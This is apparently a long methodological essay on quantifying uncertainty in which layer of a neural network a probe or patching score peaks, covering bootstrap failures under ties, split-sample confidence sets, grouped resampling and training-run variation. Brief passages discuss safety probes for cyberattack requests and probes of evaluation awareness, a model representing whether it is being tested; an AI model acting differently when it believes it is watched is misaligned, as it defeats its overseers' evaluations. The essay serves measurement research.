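*Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) gives the general theory for ranks, where the peak is rank 1. It proves that the ordinary bootstrap gets the distribution of a rank right in large samples only if there are no ties or near ties. Otherwise, the bootstrap's estimate of that distribution stays random however large the sample is. In one example, five candidates are tied, but one happens to score one standard error too high. Its average rank over the resamples is 1.95, when the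 correct value is 3, and the variance of its rank is 1.4 instead of 2. The bootstrap is therefore biased towards the lucky candidate and understates the variance of its rank. If the candidates were layers, the lucky one would be the peak in about 49 per cent of resamples, when the correct share is 20 per cent.

The theory shows that, in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap still correctly identifies which ranks a candidate could take, even though it gets their probabilities wrong. So it is risky to dismiss a layer because it was the peak in only 3 per cent of the resamples.

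### Drawing fewer items

Hall and Miller's remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws only $m$ rows in each resample, with $m$ smaller than $n$. A's share becomes

$$P^*(\text{A first}) \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\cdot\frac{\hat\delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

The factor $\sqrt{m/n}$ shrinks the lead that a layer has by chance, relative to the noise. If $m$ is a tenth of $n$, then in 95 per cent of experiments each of two tied layers will be the peak in between 27 and 73 per cent of resamples. With the ordinary bootstrap, that range is 2.5 to 97.5 per cent.

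Smaller resamples also weaken real leads. With 1,000 items and 6 per cent disagreement, a layer that trails by 2 points beats the leader in only 0.5 per cent of ordinary resamples, but in 21 per cent of resamples of 100 items. So $m$ must be small enough to remove the effect of luck and large enough to preserve real differences. In theory, $m$ should grow without limit as $n$ does, while $m/n$ shrinks towards zero. This bootstrap then gives the right distribution if every gap between candidates is either much larger than $1/\sqrt{m}$ or much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$. It can fail for gaps in between, such as the half-point gap in the earlier two-layer example, which is 0.65 standard errors.

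Hall and Miller choose $m$ by estimating how often each candidate should outrank each other one, then picking the value that makes the bootstrap frequencies match those estimates best. The estimate includes a correction factor that theory doesn't fully determine, though they report that the resulting $m$ is fairly insensitive to it. They applied the method to 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, ranked by the percentage of final exams that earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95 per cent intervals averaging more than 14 places. The tuned bootstrap used 35.5 per cent of each school's exams, and its intervals were 58 per cent longer on average, with the longest covering 81 per cent of the possible ranks. The 35.5 per cent was tuned to those data, so a study of layers would have to tune its own value.

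Hall and Miller also warn about drawing whole rows, as step 2 of the recipe does, but their warning concerns data such as measurements of thousands of genes in a few dozen people. The columns in such data are only weakly related, and the analyst wants to hold one column fixed while the others vary. Whole-row resampling makes that impossible because fixing one column fixes them all, so Hall and Miller suggest resampling each column independently. The columns of a layer profile are strongly related, and independent resampling would discard that information.

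### Choosing the best of 100 probes

A related failure occurs when the bootstrap resamples the candidates from which a winner is picked. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds, kept the version with the lowest validation loss and reported its test loss. They wanted to know how much that test loss would vary with a different set of 100 seeds.

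Resampling the seeds with replacement gives a degenerate distribution, because the same few seeds are selected repeatedly. The best seed appears in 63 per cent of resamples and is selected each time. The second-best is selected in another 23 per cent and the third-best in 9 per cent, so about 95 per cent of the bootstrap distribution consists of just three values. Kramár and colleagues instead fit a continuous distribution to the 100 pairs of validation and test losses, draw 100 new pairs from it, select the pair with the best validation loss and record its test loss. They repeat this 20,000 times and report the middle 95 per cent of the recorded losses.

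The bootstrap for a peak layer should resample items and keep the set of layers fixed. Smoothing makes sense for seeds because the 100 used are a sample from an unlimited number of possible seeds, but a network's layers are not a sample, and no layer exists between 12 and 13.

### A tested parallel: locating genes

Geneticists have a very similar problem, and they have tested the bootstrap on cases where the answer is known. To find a gene that influences a trait such as blood pressure in animals, they score each position along a chromosome by how much better the data fit if the gene is there than if there is no such gene. This score, on a logarithmic scale, is called the LOD. The peak of the LOD curve is the estimated location, and they look for the gene within an interval around it. They observe the animals' DNA only at certain points, called markers, and infer what lies between.

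In *Poor Performance of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2006), Manichaikul, Dupuis and colleagues simulated a genetic cross with one gene on a chromosome 100 centimorgans (units of genetic distance) long and a marker every 10 centimorgans. For each of 101 gene positions, they made 10,000 data sets of 200 offspring and bootstrapped each data set 1,000 times. The 95 per cent interval contained the gene about 99 per cent of the time when the gene was exactly at a marker, but only 92.5 per cent when it was right beside one.

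They argue that sorting the results by estimated location is more useful, because a researcher knows the estimate but not the true location. When the estimate fell on a marker, coverage was about 92 per cent. Estimates often fall on markers because LOD curves tend to peak there. In a real data set of 250 mice, 79 per cent of 10,000 bootstrap peaks landed on one of just 20 markers.

The bootstrap intervals were also far too wide, averaging 45 centimorgans. The simplest alternative is to keep every position whose LOD is within 1 of the maximum, which gives a near-best set with a tolerance measured in statistical evidence. Those intervals averaged 24 centimorgans, and an approximate Bayesian version averaged 29. Both had much steadier coverage than the bootstrap. Researchers had earlier concluded from smaller simulations that the bootstrap was fine.

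Much of the bootstrap's problem in gene mapping came from estimates clustering at markers, although a gene can lie between them. Layers differ in this respect because the peak layer is always one of the layers tested. In both cases, though, the coverage of a bootstrap interval depends on where the true peak is, so a nominal 95 per cent needs to be checked by simulation.

Evidence from gene mapping also supports repeating the full fitting procedure in every resample. A common mapping method first selects background markers to control for other genes. Crossett, Lauter and Love (2010), in *An Empirical Method for Establishing Positional Confidence Intervals*, compared bootstraps that repeated this selection in every resample with ones that reused the original selection. Intervals from the full procedure consistently captured the gene, while reusing the selection gave slightly narrower intervals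 that missed it unacceptably often, especially where markers were dense. Reusing a probe's tuned settings in every resample similarly leaves out part of the fitting procedure.

To handle ties, *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* takes the central 95 per cent of the bootstrap peaks and then extends the interval to every marker that the data can't distinguish from the ones at its ends. The same rule can be applied to layers by adding any layer whose column in the score matrix is identical to that of an endpoint.

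Geneticists still use the bootstrap, sometimes with a safeguard. Sasani, Quinlan and Harris (2024), in *Epistasis between mutator alleles contributes to germline mutation spectrum variability*, report a 90 per cent bootstrap interval for the location of a gene that affects mutation rates in mice. Citing the method's poor coverage, they also searched 5 million DNA letters on either side of the peak and found another plausible candidate, *Mbd4*, just outside the interval.

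### Testing each layer against its strongest rival

The intervals that did better in gene mapping ask of each position whether the data are compatible with it. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, turn this idea into a confidence set for the best of any list of candidates. They describe it for the smallest mean, such as the lowest loss, but it works the same way for the highest score. To decide whether layer $r$ stays in the set:

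1. Split the test items at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the layer with the highest accuracy other than $r$. This is the rival, $\hat{k}$.
3. On the second half, compute for each item the rival's score minus $r$'s score. Let $\bar d$ be the mean of these differences, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $n_2$ the number of items.
4. Remove layer $r$ if

$$t_r = \frac{\bar d\,\sqrt{n_2}}{s_d} > 1.645$$

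The number 1.645 is the one-sided 5 per cent cut-off of the bell curve. Repeating the test for every layer gives the confidence set, which contains all the layers that the test does not reject. This takes less work than it seems to, because the leader on the first half is the rival of every other layer, and the runner-up is the leader's rival.

Splitting the items makes the test valid. If $r$ is a best layer, no other layer has a higher expected score, so whichever rival is chosen on the first half, the test on the second half will wrongly remove $r$ at most about 5 per cent of the time. A badly chosen rival makes poor layers harder to remove but does not raise this limit. If the same items were used to choose the rival and to run the test, the rival would tend to be a layer that scored well on those items by chance, and the test would reject too often. The test also needs no correction for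 the number of layers, because the true peak layer is tested only once.

In symbols, let $\Theta$ be the set of truly best layers, which has more than one member if there is a tie, and $\hat C$ the confidence set. Kim and Ramdas prove that for large samples

$$P(r \in \hat C) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } r \in \Theta$$

where $\alpha$ is the error rate, here 0.05. This holds with exact ties, near ties, strong correlation between layers and any number of layers.

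When layers tie for best, the 95 per cent applies to each of them separately, which Kim and Ramdas call pointwise coverage. If layers 12 and 13 tie, each is in the set with a probability of at least 95 per cent, but the probability that both are may be as low as 90 per cent. Weak coverage requires only that at least one best layer is in the set, and uniform coverage requires that all of them are. The simplest way to get uniform coverage is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of layers, which makes the set larger. If there is a single true peak, the three kinds of coverage are equivalent.

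The proof relies on the normal approximation, which is poor when the two probes disagree on only a few items in the second half. An exact sign test on those items is safer in that case. At the ceiling, the probes agree on every item, so there is nothing to test and all the tied layers are correctly kept. The bootstrap instead gives an interval of zero width.

A layer can stay in the set because it is good or because there are too few data to remove it, so a large set is not evidence of a broad plateau. The method also requires a score averaged over items, such as accuracy, log loss or a patching effect computed for each prompt. AUROC would need a different test because it compares pairs of items. The bootstrap can still be used with AUROC by recomputing it on each resample.

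Splitting makes each test less sensitive because it uses only half the items. A layer has to trail by about 2.33 full-data standard errors before the test is likely to remove it. The alternative is to use all the items, run a paired test of each layer against every other, and apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of other layers. The cut-off is then 2.24 standard errors for a five-layer network and 2.95 for a 32-layer one, so splitting has the lower cut-off in networks with more than about six layers.

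The result also depends on how the items are split into the two halves. Kim and Ramdas reduce this dependence by averaging the test statistic over ten random splits, with an adjusted cut-off. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025) study the same idea for a much wider class of problems in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*. They suggest swapping the halves and combining the sets by majority vote. The resulting sets can be disconnected, which they consider a drawback. For layers this is an advantage, because a profile with two separate good zones should have a confidence set with two pieces.

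### Two other confidence sets

The best-known method of this kind is the model confidence set of Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011). *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) describes the aim as finding all the models whose performance is statistically indistinguishable from the best. The procedure starts with every candidate and tests whether they are all equally good. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst candidate and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. The procedure is intended to guarantee uniform coverage.

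Kim and Ramdas report a gap in the proof. It assumes that the test is reliable for any group of candidates fixed in advance, but the groups that the procedure tests depend on the data. The guarantee therefore needs stronger assumptions than the original paper states, though the method may still work in practice. The method is also slow. With 100 candidates and 1,000 observations, one run at the default settings took 633 seconds, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the split test.

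Like Kim and Ramdas, Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024) aim for pointwise coverage. They combine cross-validation with a weighted comparison against many rivals, so they don't need to set aside half the data just to pick one rival. Their theory assumes bounded scores, and accuracy is bounded.

Kim and Ramdas compared the methods on simulated data with 100 candidates, 1,000 observations and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. The table includes a bootstrap method for ranks by Mogstad and colleagues (2024) and a noise-adjusted version of the split test that picks the rival with the largest lead relative to its standard error. In the first column, one candidate is best and all the others, including the one under test, trail it by 0.1 standard deviations. In the second, three candidates tie for best, the one under test trails them by 0.05, and the rest are far worse. The last column shows how often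 each method wrongly removed a candidate tied for best, which should be at most 5 per cent.

| Method | Removes a worse candidate, one best | Removes a worse candidate, three tied | Wrongly removes a tied best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split test | 50.1% | 42.6% | 4.7% |
| Split test, noise-adjusted | 93.1% | 47.7% | 4.6% |
| Noise-adjusted, ten splits | 98.8% | 69.7% | 5.2% |
| Mogstad and colleagues | 98.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% |
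| Zhang, Lee and Lei | 18.1% | 78.6% | 6.7% |
| Model confidence set | 0.8% | 64.6% | 4.0% |

The noise adjustment should matter for layers because it favours neighbours as rivals. Neighbouring layers share mistakes, so even a small lead over one is easy to detect. The method of Zhang, Lee and Lei removed the most candidates in the second setting, but it exceeded its target error rate, and in separate simulations the excess didn't shrink as the sample grew. The split test's inventors ran these simulations, and the settings with many nearly tied candidates suit their test. The model confidence set is designed to meet a stricter guarantee than the other methods, so it should remove fewer candidates.

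Kim and Ramdas found that a Bonferroni correction also had very low power, only 2.5 per cent in the first setting. But its power fell as the correlation rose, which suggests that they did not pair the observations. A paired version should remove the worse candidate about 96 per cent of the time in that setting.

### Five layers by both methods

Consider a five-layer network tested on 1,000 items. On 850 of them the five probes are either all right or all wrong. Each layer also has 30 items, 15 in each half, on which it alone differs from the other four, so any two layers disagree on 60 items, or 6 per cent. The table gives the number of correct answers, the share of resamples that each layer wins (with ties split equally) and the statistic $t_r$ from the split test:

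| Layer | Correct, all 1,000 | First half | Second half | Ordinary bootstrap | Bootstrap with m = 300 | $t_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 816 | 408 | 408 | 0% | 0% | 3.32 |
| 2 | 844 | 424 | 420 | 0.7% | 6% | 1.10 |
| 3 | 860 | 428 | 432 | 69% | 57% | −1.10 |
| 4 | 856 | 430 | 426 | 30% | 36% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 836 | 418 | 418 | under 0.1% | 1% | 1.46 |

The observed peak is layer 3. In the ordinary bootstrap, the peak is at layer 3 or 4 in more than 99 per cent of resamples, so the 95 per cent percentile interval is 3–4. The two layers tie in about 4.5 per cent of resamples, and assigning every tie to the earlier layer would raise layer 3's share to about 71 per cent. With only 300 items drawn per resample, the peak is at layer 2 in 6 per cent of resamples, and the interval becomes 2–4. The value 300 is only illustrative, and a smaller one would probably add layer 5 to the interval.

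In the split test, layer 4 leads on the first half, so it is the rival of layers 1, 2, 3 and 5, and layer 3 is the rival of layer 4. On the second half, layer 4 beats layer 2 by 6 items. The two layers disagree on 30 items in that half, so the standard deviation of the difference is about $\sqrt{30} = 5.5$, and $t_2 = 1.10$. Only $t_1$ exceeds 1.645, so the confidence set is layers 2 to 5.

Swapping the halves removes layer 5 and leaves layers 2 to 4. Layer 3 now leads on the half that picks the rival, and it beats layer 5 by 10 items on the other half, which gives $t_5 = 1.83$. An experimenter who ran both versions and reported the smaller set would lose the guarantee. Keeping only the layers that pass both tests can double the risk of excluding a true peak, so each test would have to run at 2.5 per cent, with a cut-off of 1.96. Layer 5 then passes both and stays in the set. The paired Bonferroni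 test uses all 1,000 items and does slightly better here. Its cut-off is 2.24, so it removes layer 5, which trails layer 3 by 3.11 standard errors, and keeps layer 2, which trails by 2.07.

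## What has to be resampled: test items, prompts, probes or whole models?

The confidence sets for the five-layer network show which layers might have come first with a different sample of 1,000 test items. They do not account for variation in the dataset, the wording of the prompts or the network itself, all of which stayed fixed. An interval covers only the variation that the experimenter resampled, so what to resample depends on how general the claim is.

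| What could have been different | Claim that needs it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | "The peak is here in this model on this dataset" | Resample items, or groups of related items |
| Probe training data and random seed | The same claim, if a trained probe supplies the score | Resample the training items and refit with a new seed |
| Prompt wording | "The peak is here for this task" | Write several wordings and resample them |
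| Dataset | "The peak is here for this task" | Use several datasets and show a profile for each |
| Token position, pooling and similar settings | "The peak doesn't depend on how we measured it" | Repeat the analysis under each reasonable setting |
| Training run of the network | "Models of this kind peak here" | Train several networks and resample them |

Researchers choose the token position and pooling method rather than drawing them at random from a population, so resampling them would give a probability without a clear meaning. Listing the peak under each setting is better, since the pooling method alone can move a peak from one end of a network to the other.

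When the score comes from a trained probe, resampling only the test items is not enough, even for the narrowest claim. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of syntax probes at one fixed layer under three random seeds. For one Llama model, all three seeds gave 0.625. For the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, they gave 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625. Each layer has its own probe, so changing the seed can shift the score this much at one layer but not at the next. The seed matters much less for probes with a single best solution, such as regularised logistic regression, but their scores still depend on the training data.

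### Items that come in groups

Test items are often related. A dataset may fill one sentence template with 200 city names, or ask a dozen questions about the same document. The bootstrap then has to draw whole groups:

1. List the groups (templates, documents or pairs), and draw from the list at random with replacement until the sample has as many groups as the original.
2. Include every item of each drawn group, and include them twice if the group came up twice.
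3. Compute the layer profile and record its peak.

In a patching experiment, a clean prompt and its corrupted partner make up one item, so resampling must keep them together. The same goes for a true statement and the false one made from it by changing a word. If the procedure refits probes, each group must also stay within a single fold. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes models for whether an answer is correct, assigns folds by question for this reason.

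A study can account for grouping when it splits its data but not when it computes its intervals. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, patched models that read values off bar charts. From a pool of 5,932 questions about 500 charts, they selected 500 questions for each type of patch. In one experiment, they chose layers using 100 of these questions and measured effects on the other 400, with no chart in both sets. But they computed the error bands on their layer curves by resampling the 400 questions individually, rather than by chart. If several of those questions share a chart, the bands are probably too narrow.

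How much grouping matters depends on the size of the groups and on how alike their members are. For groups of $m$ items, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for unrelated items by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. For a peak, the relevant variance is in the difference between two layers. A template that is equally hard at every layer lowers the whole profile and leaves the peak where it was. The peak moves only if different templates favour different layers.

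### An invented example with six templates

Suppose a researcher patches each layer of a 32-layer model, using 1,200 prompts made from six templates, 200 from each. Two templates peak at layer 7, two at layer 16 and two at layer 24. For a template that peaks at layer $p$, the average patching effect at layer $\ell$ is

$$R(\ell) = 0.9 - 0.001\,(\ell - p)^2$$

The average over all six templates is 0.8490 at layer 14, 0.8513 at layer 15, 0.8517 at layer 16 and 0.8500 at layer 17, so the observed peak is layer 16. Suppose also that the difference between two adjacent layers has a standard deviation of 0.025 across prompts.

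When prompts are resampled, the standard error of the difference between adjacent layers is $0.025/\sqrt{1200} = 0.00072$. Layer 15 is lower than layer 16 by less than half a standard error, and is higher in about 32 per cent of resamples. Layer 17 is lower than layer 16 by 2.3 standard errors, and is higher in only 1 per cent. To be the peak, layer 14 would have to be higher than layer 15, which happens in fewer than one resample in a thousand. The 95 per cent interval for the peak is therefore layers 15–16.

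**Resampling templates.** Curves of this shape add up to a curve of the same shape, which peaks at the average of the drawn templates' peaks. For example, if a resample contains four draws that peak at layer 7 and two that peak at layer 16, the combined peak is at $(4 \times 7 + 2 \times 16)/6 = 10$. Across all possible draws, the peak is below layer 10 in 1 per cent of resamples, at layer 10 in 3 per cent, at layer 21 in 3 per cent and above layer 21 in 1 per cent. So the 95 per cent interval is layers 10–21, which is twelve layers wide.

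Both intervals are correct, but they support different claims. Layers 15–16 is the interval for prompts made from these six templates in equal numbers. A claim about where the task itself peaks implies that other templates would give a similar result, so its interval is layers 10–21. In this example, about 31 per cent of the variance in the difference between adjacent layers lies between templates, so the factor above is about 62, and the 1,200 prompts locate the task's peak about as precisely as 19 unrelated prompts would.

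Making more prompts from the same templates doesn't help. With a hundred times as many, the prompt-based interval would shrink to layer 16 alone, but the template-based interval would still span twelve layers. The template-based interval is itself slightly too narrow, because a bootstrap over $g$ groups shrinks the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{(g-1)/g}$, which makes it about 9 per cent too small for six groups. The researcher should also report the six separate peaks, since no template in this example peaks at layer 15 and only two peak at layer 16.

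### When every item appears in every wording

Each template contains its own items, so drawing a template determines which items come with it. In other designs, called crossed designs, the experimenter puts every item into every wording. Resampling a crossed design means drawing the wordings and the items separately, then using every combination of the drawn wordings and items.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used a crossed design to study evaluation awareness, the property whose peak Manek found at very different depths in different models. The usual method takes prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use, and subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other. This gives a direction at each layer. The reported score is based on how well that direction separates 400 new items, each labelled as test or real use:

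$$\max_\ell \left|\mathrm{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5\right|$$

Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing real use, then paired each announcement with each description around identical task text. Scoring the 36 pairings for each of four Qwen2.5 models on each of four blocks of items gives 576 scores.

The correlation between the score and model size depended heavily on which prompts Noël paired. One of the test prompts describes a trial monitored by an oversight team. Contrasting it with a prompt about an agent midway through a live job gave a correlation of 0.94, while contrasting it with a private everyday chat gave −0.82. Of all 36 pairings, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones.

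Noël then split the variance of the scores into components. Differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent. The same design gave 3.2 per cent for Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent for OLMo-2, so the share varied between model families but was small in each. Noël also scored the Qwen2.5 models under 12 implementations that all fit the published description of the method but differed in details such as which layers enter the maximum, whether the average includes blank tokens, and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. When implementation was added as a fourth factor, it accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other component.

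These shares concern the height of the peak score, not the layer where it occurs. A new prompt could raise the peak without moving it, or move it to another layer without changing its height. Noël examined the peak's location only in a separate reanalysis of Manek's data, and that reanalysis resampled items but not prompts.

### Why more items can't fix a prompt effect

The most useful part of the design for our purposes is its account of what averaging can remove. Noël measures reliability, the share of the variance in measured differences between models that reflects real differences. With $k$ prompt pairings and $n$ blocks of items, it is

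$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models. The model-by-prompt interaction, $\sigma_{mw}^2$, measures how much the differences between models' scores depend on the prompt, and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ does the same for items. The remaining variance is $\sigma_{res}^2$. The formula leaves out the effect of a prompt that raises every model's score equally, because it doesn't change the comparison between models.

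The interaction term is divided by $k$ but not by $n$. Suppose that one prompt adds 0.05 to model A's score and subtracts 0.05 from model B's on every item. That prompt produces a false gap of 0.10 however many items are tested. Averaging out the gap requires other prompts with different effects.

In Noël's data, the model-by-prompt interaction was 13.4 times the model-by-item interaction. With one pairing, reliability reaches only 0.021 even with unlimited items, which implies that the model-by-prompt variance is about 47 times the variance between models, since $1/(1+47) = 0.021$. With unlimited pairings and a fixed number of items, reliability reaches 0.541, still below the conventional target of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine pairings would reach that target if the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. With the differences Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of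 pairings would reach it without more items.

The six-template example contains the same kind of interaction, but between templates and layers. Resampling items from a single template can't measure the size of this interaction. Noël's figures don't show its size in real models either, because they are maxima over layers and don't include the layer where each maximum occurred.

The 36 pairings come from crossing only 12 prompts, each used six times, so they are far from independent. Treating them as independent raised the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629. A bootstrap should draw the test prompts and the real-use prompts separately, then use all the pairings between the drawn prompts.

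### Several datasets

A dataset is one researcher's choice of how to represent a task, and others would choose differently. Researchers could resample datasets as they do templates, but few studies have enough datasets. With three, only ten different resamples are possible, and a random resample has a one in nine chance of containing the same dataset three times. Plotting the three datasets' profiles is more informative than any interval computed from them.

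*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) tests a claim about depth more broadly. In the middle of the network, the states at different positions in a multiple-choice prompt vary together along only a few directions, and later they spread out again. The paper found this dip in 14 models on 12 benchmarks. The dip remained when the prompts were rewritten and the answer options changed, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one dataset or phrasing. Its location is less precise, because most of the profiles sample only five depths, a quarter of the network apart. Some of the checks with rewritten prompts measured every layer, and the dip appeared there too.

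### Several training runs

Training a network again, with new random starting weights and the data in a new order, gives a different network. A claim about one released model can ignore this, but a claim about BERT or about 7-billion-parameter transformers can't. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times to make such claims testable. They also devised a bootstrap that resamples networks and test items together:

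1. Draw 25 networks at random with replacement from the 25.
2. Separately, draw as many test items as there are in the test set, also with replacement.
3. Average the scores of all the drawn networks on all the drawn items.
4. Repeat many times. They used 1,000 resamples.

To compare two methods, the procedure must use the same drawn items for both. If the researchers applied both methods to the same 25 networks (a paired design), it also uses the same drawn networks for both. If each method has its own networks, the procedure draws them separately. When a network has several further training runs, the procedure averages over these runs first.

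Sellam and colleagues used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias by training on text with swapped pronouns. One continued the training of existing networks and the other started from scratch. The bias score is the correlation between a model's bias on each of 60 occupations and the real gender balance of those occupations. Training from scratch lowered it from 0.256 to 0.192. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference has the opposite sign:

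| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Networks only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Networks and occupations | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the networks would have reported a clear improvement. For this score, Sellam and colleagues correctly resampled whole occupations rather than the test's 720 individual sentences. For plain accuracy, they resampled single sentences, which treats a dozen sentences about the same occupation as unrelated.

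For layer profiles, the experimenter needs a stored score for each network, item and layer. Each resample then gives an average profile, and the experimenter records the layer where it peaks. Sellam and colleagues' proof covers averages, and they expect it to extend to scores such as AUROC. The proof doesn't cover the argmax that picks the peak layer, so near ties between layers cause the same problems as in any other bootstrap. However, the method can directly test the difference in average score between two layers, because that difference is itself an average and two layers of the same networks form a paired design.

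This procedure locates the peak of the average profile, which may not match the peak of any particular network. If half the networks peak at layer 5 and half at layer 15, the average may peak at either layer or in between. To predict where a newly trained network will peak, we need the peak layer of each network separately. The range from the lowest to the highest peak layer among $g$ networks will include the next network's peak with a probability of at least $(g-1)/(g+1)$, which is 67 per cent for five networks, 82 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for 25.

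### How much layer profiles vary between training runs

The most direct evidence comes from *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), which probed five of the MultiBERTs networks on nine language tasks. Each probe read a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights. The average layer under these weights, called the centre of gravity, varied little between the five networks, but the directions that the probes used were nearly unrelated, at angles of more than 80 degrees. A task's depth can therefore be reproducible across networks that represent the task differently.

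That is encouraging, but a centre of gravity is stable even for a flat profile, and weights learned together aren't separate scores for each layer. The study also shows that depth depends on how long the network has trained. In the first thousand steps, all nine tasks moved into the lower half of the network. They gradually took up distinct depths over the first 500,000 of 2 million steps, as topic classification moved down and sentiment moved up.

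*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger collection of networks, with ten training runs for each of five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, but it hasn't yet settled the question. Probe scores were largely stable between runs, although two of the ten runs at the largest size had unstable training and performed worse. The probes read a mixture of layers, so the study reports no peak layers. The released networks could be used to measure peak layers, provided the chosen runs do differ from one another. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that an additional set of runs, labelled as having different weight seeds, differs in neither starting weights nor data order. Resampling those runs would make a peak look far more reproducible than it is.

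Individual attention heads, the units that move information between positions, can appear in different layers in different training runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared nine training runs of the six-layer Pythia-14M to find the head that attends most to a word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "marinated" before "lamb". The head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in most of the others, although it developed at about the same point in training each time. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that heads that attend to the previous word also developed at consistent times but in varying layers. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of each of several small models. Heads in the middle layers were the hardest to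 match between copies, and their closest counterparts were often in a neighbouring layer. The residual stream was much more stable, so a probe profile, which is measured on the residual stream, may vary less between runs than the location of a single head.

The peaks of different networks can also split evenly between two neighbouring layers when the networks don't really differ, as happened in Jiang's Mamba networks when probe accuracy tied at the ceiling. To rule this out, a study of several training runs needs a confidence set for each network's peak layer as well as a comparison of the peaks.

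## When does the evidence show that two tasks peak at different depths?

A confidence set contains the layers that could be the true peak of one task. A claim that tasks A and B peak at different depths is about the difference between two true peaks,

$$D = \ell^*_B - \ell^*_A$$

and the null hypothesis, which the data have to rule out, is that $D = 0$. When layers tie, each task has a set of best layers, $\Theta_A$ or $\Theta_B$, and the null hypothesis is that these sets have at least one layer in common. If layers 12 and 13 tie for task A and layers 13 and 14 tie for task B, layer 13 is best for both, and it would be misleading to say that the tasks peak at different depths.

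### Three comparisons that fail

The simplest comparison checks whether the two observed peaks differ. Suppose that the observed peak falls at layer 3 in 69 per cent of repeats of an experiment, at layer 4 in 30 per cent and at layer 2 in 1 per cent. Two tasks that both behave like this, tested on separate items, will have different observed peaks 43 per cent of the time. If the tasks' profiles are broader, the observed peaks will differ in most experiments.

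A more careful researcher may put a 95 per cent interval around each peak and require that the intervals don't overlap. For ordinary estimates, such as two means with equal standard errors and separate data, this rule is too strict. The intervals separate only when the estimates differ by more than 2.77 times the standard error of their difference, while a direct test of the difference needs only 1.96 times. If the true difference is large enough for the direct test to detect it 80 per cent of the time, the overlap rule detects it only 51 per cent of the time.

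The rule has two further problems with peak layers. A bootstrap interval may leave out a tied layer much too often, so the rule's error rate is unknown. An interval also covers every layer between its ends. If one task has good layers only at 6 and 19 and the other only at 11 to 13, their intervals overlap even though the tasks have no good layer in common.

The third mistake is to conclude that a layer matters more for task A than for task B because its effect is significant only for A. Suppose ablating layer 10 lowers accuracy by 4 points on task A and 3 points on task B, each with a standard error of 1.8. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.10, so only the first effect is significant. But the difference between the effects is 1 point with a standard error of 2.5, which gives a p-value of 0.69.

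This mistake is common in neuroscience. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers might have been tempted to make it. Of these, 78 correctly tested the difference between the effects and 79 made the mistake at least once. In about a third of the 79, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant anyway. Some of the mistakes involved comparing brain areas, which is much like comparing layers. If lesions in one area significantly impair memory and lesions in two neighbouring areas don't, researchers still need to test whether the impairments differ before claiming that the first area has a special role.

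Testing every layer and marking the significant ones doesn't show that two tasks peak at different depths. Researchers who record brain activity over time often use a cluster-based permutation test. It joins neighbouring time points that pass a threshold into clusters, adds up the test statistics in each cluster, and compares each sum with the largest sums found in shuffled data. This gives one p-value for the whole cluster. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) argue in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect* that the test doesn't support claims about when an effect starts or stops. Rousselet (2024) reports in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* that, in Sassenhagen and Draschkow's simulation, the estimated start was too early in more than 20 per cent of runs and off by at least 40 milliseconds in more than 10 per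 cent. The same test on two layer profiles can show that the tasks differ somewhere in the network, but not that they peak in different places.

### Bootstrapping the difference

A direct approach is to bootstrap $D$ itself:

1. Make a score matrix for each task, as for a single peak.
2. If the tasks share their items, as when the same sentences have labels for both grammar and sentiment, draw one set of rows and use it for both tasks. If the items are separate, draw separately for each task. Draw anything else that the tasks share, such as templates or training runs, jointly.
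3. Find the peak of each resampled profile and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

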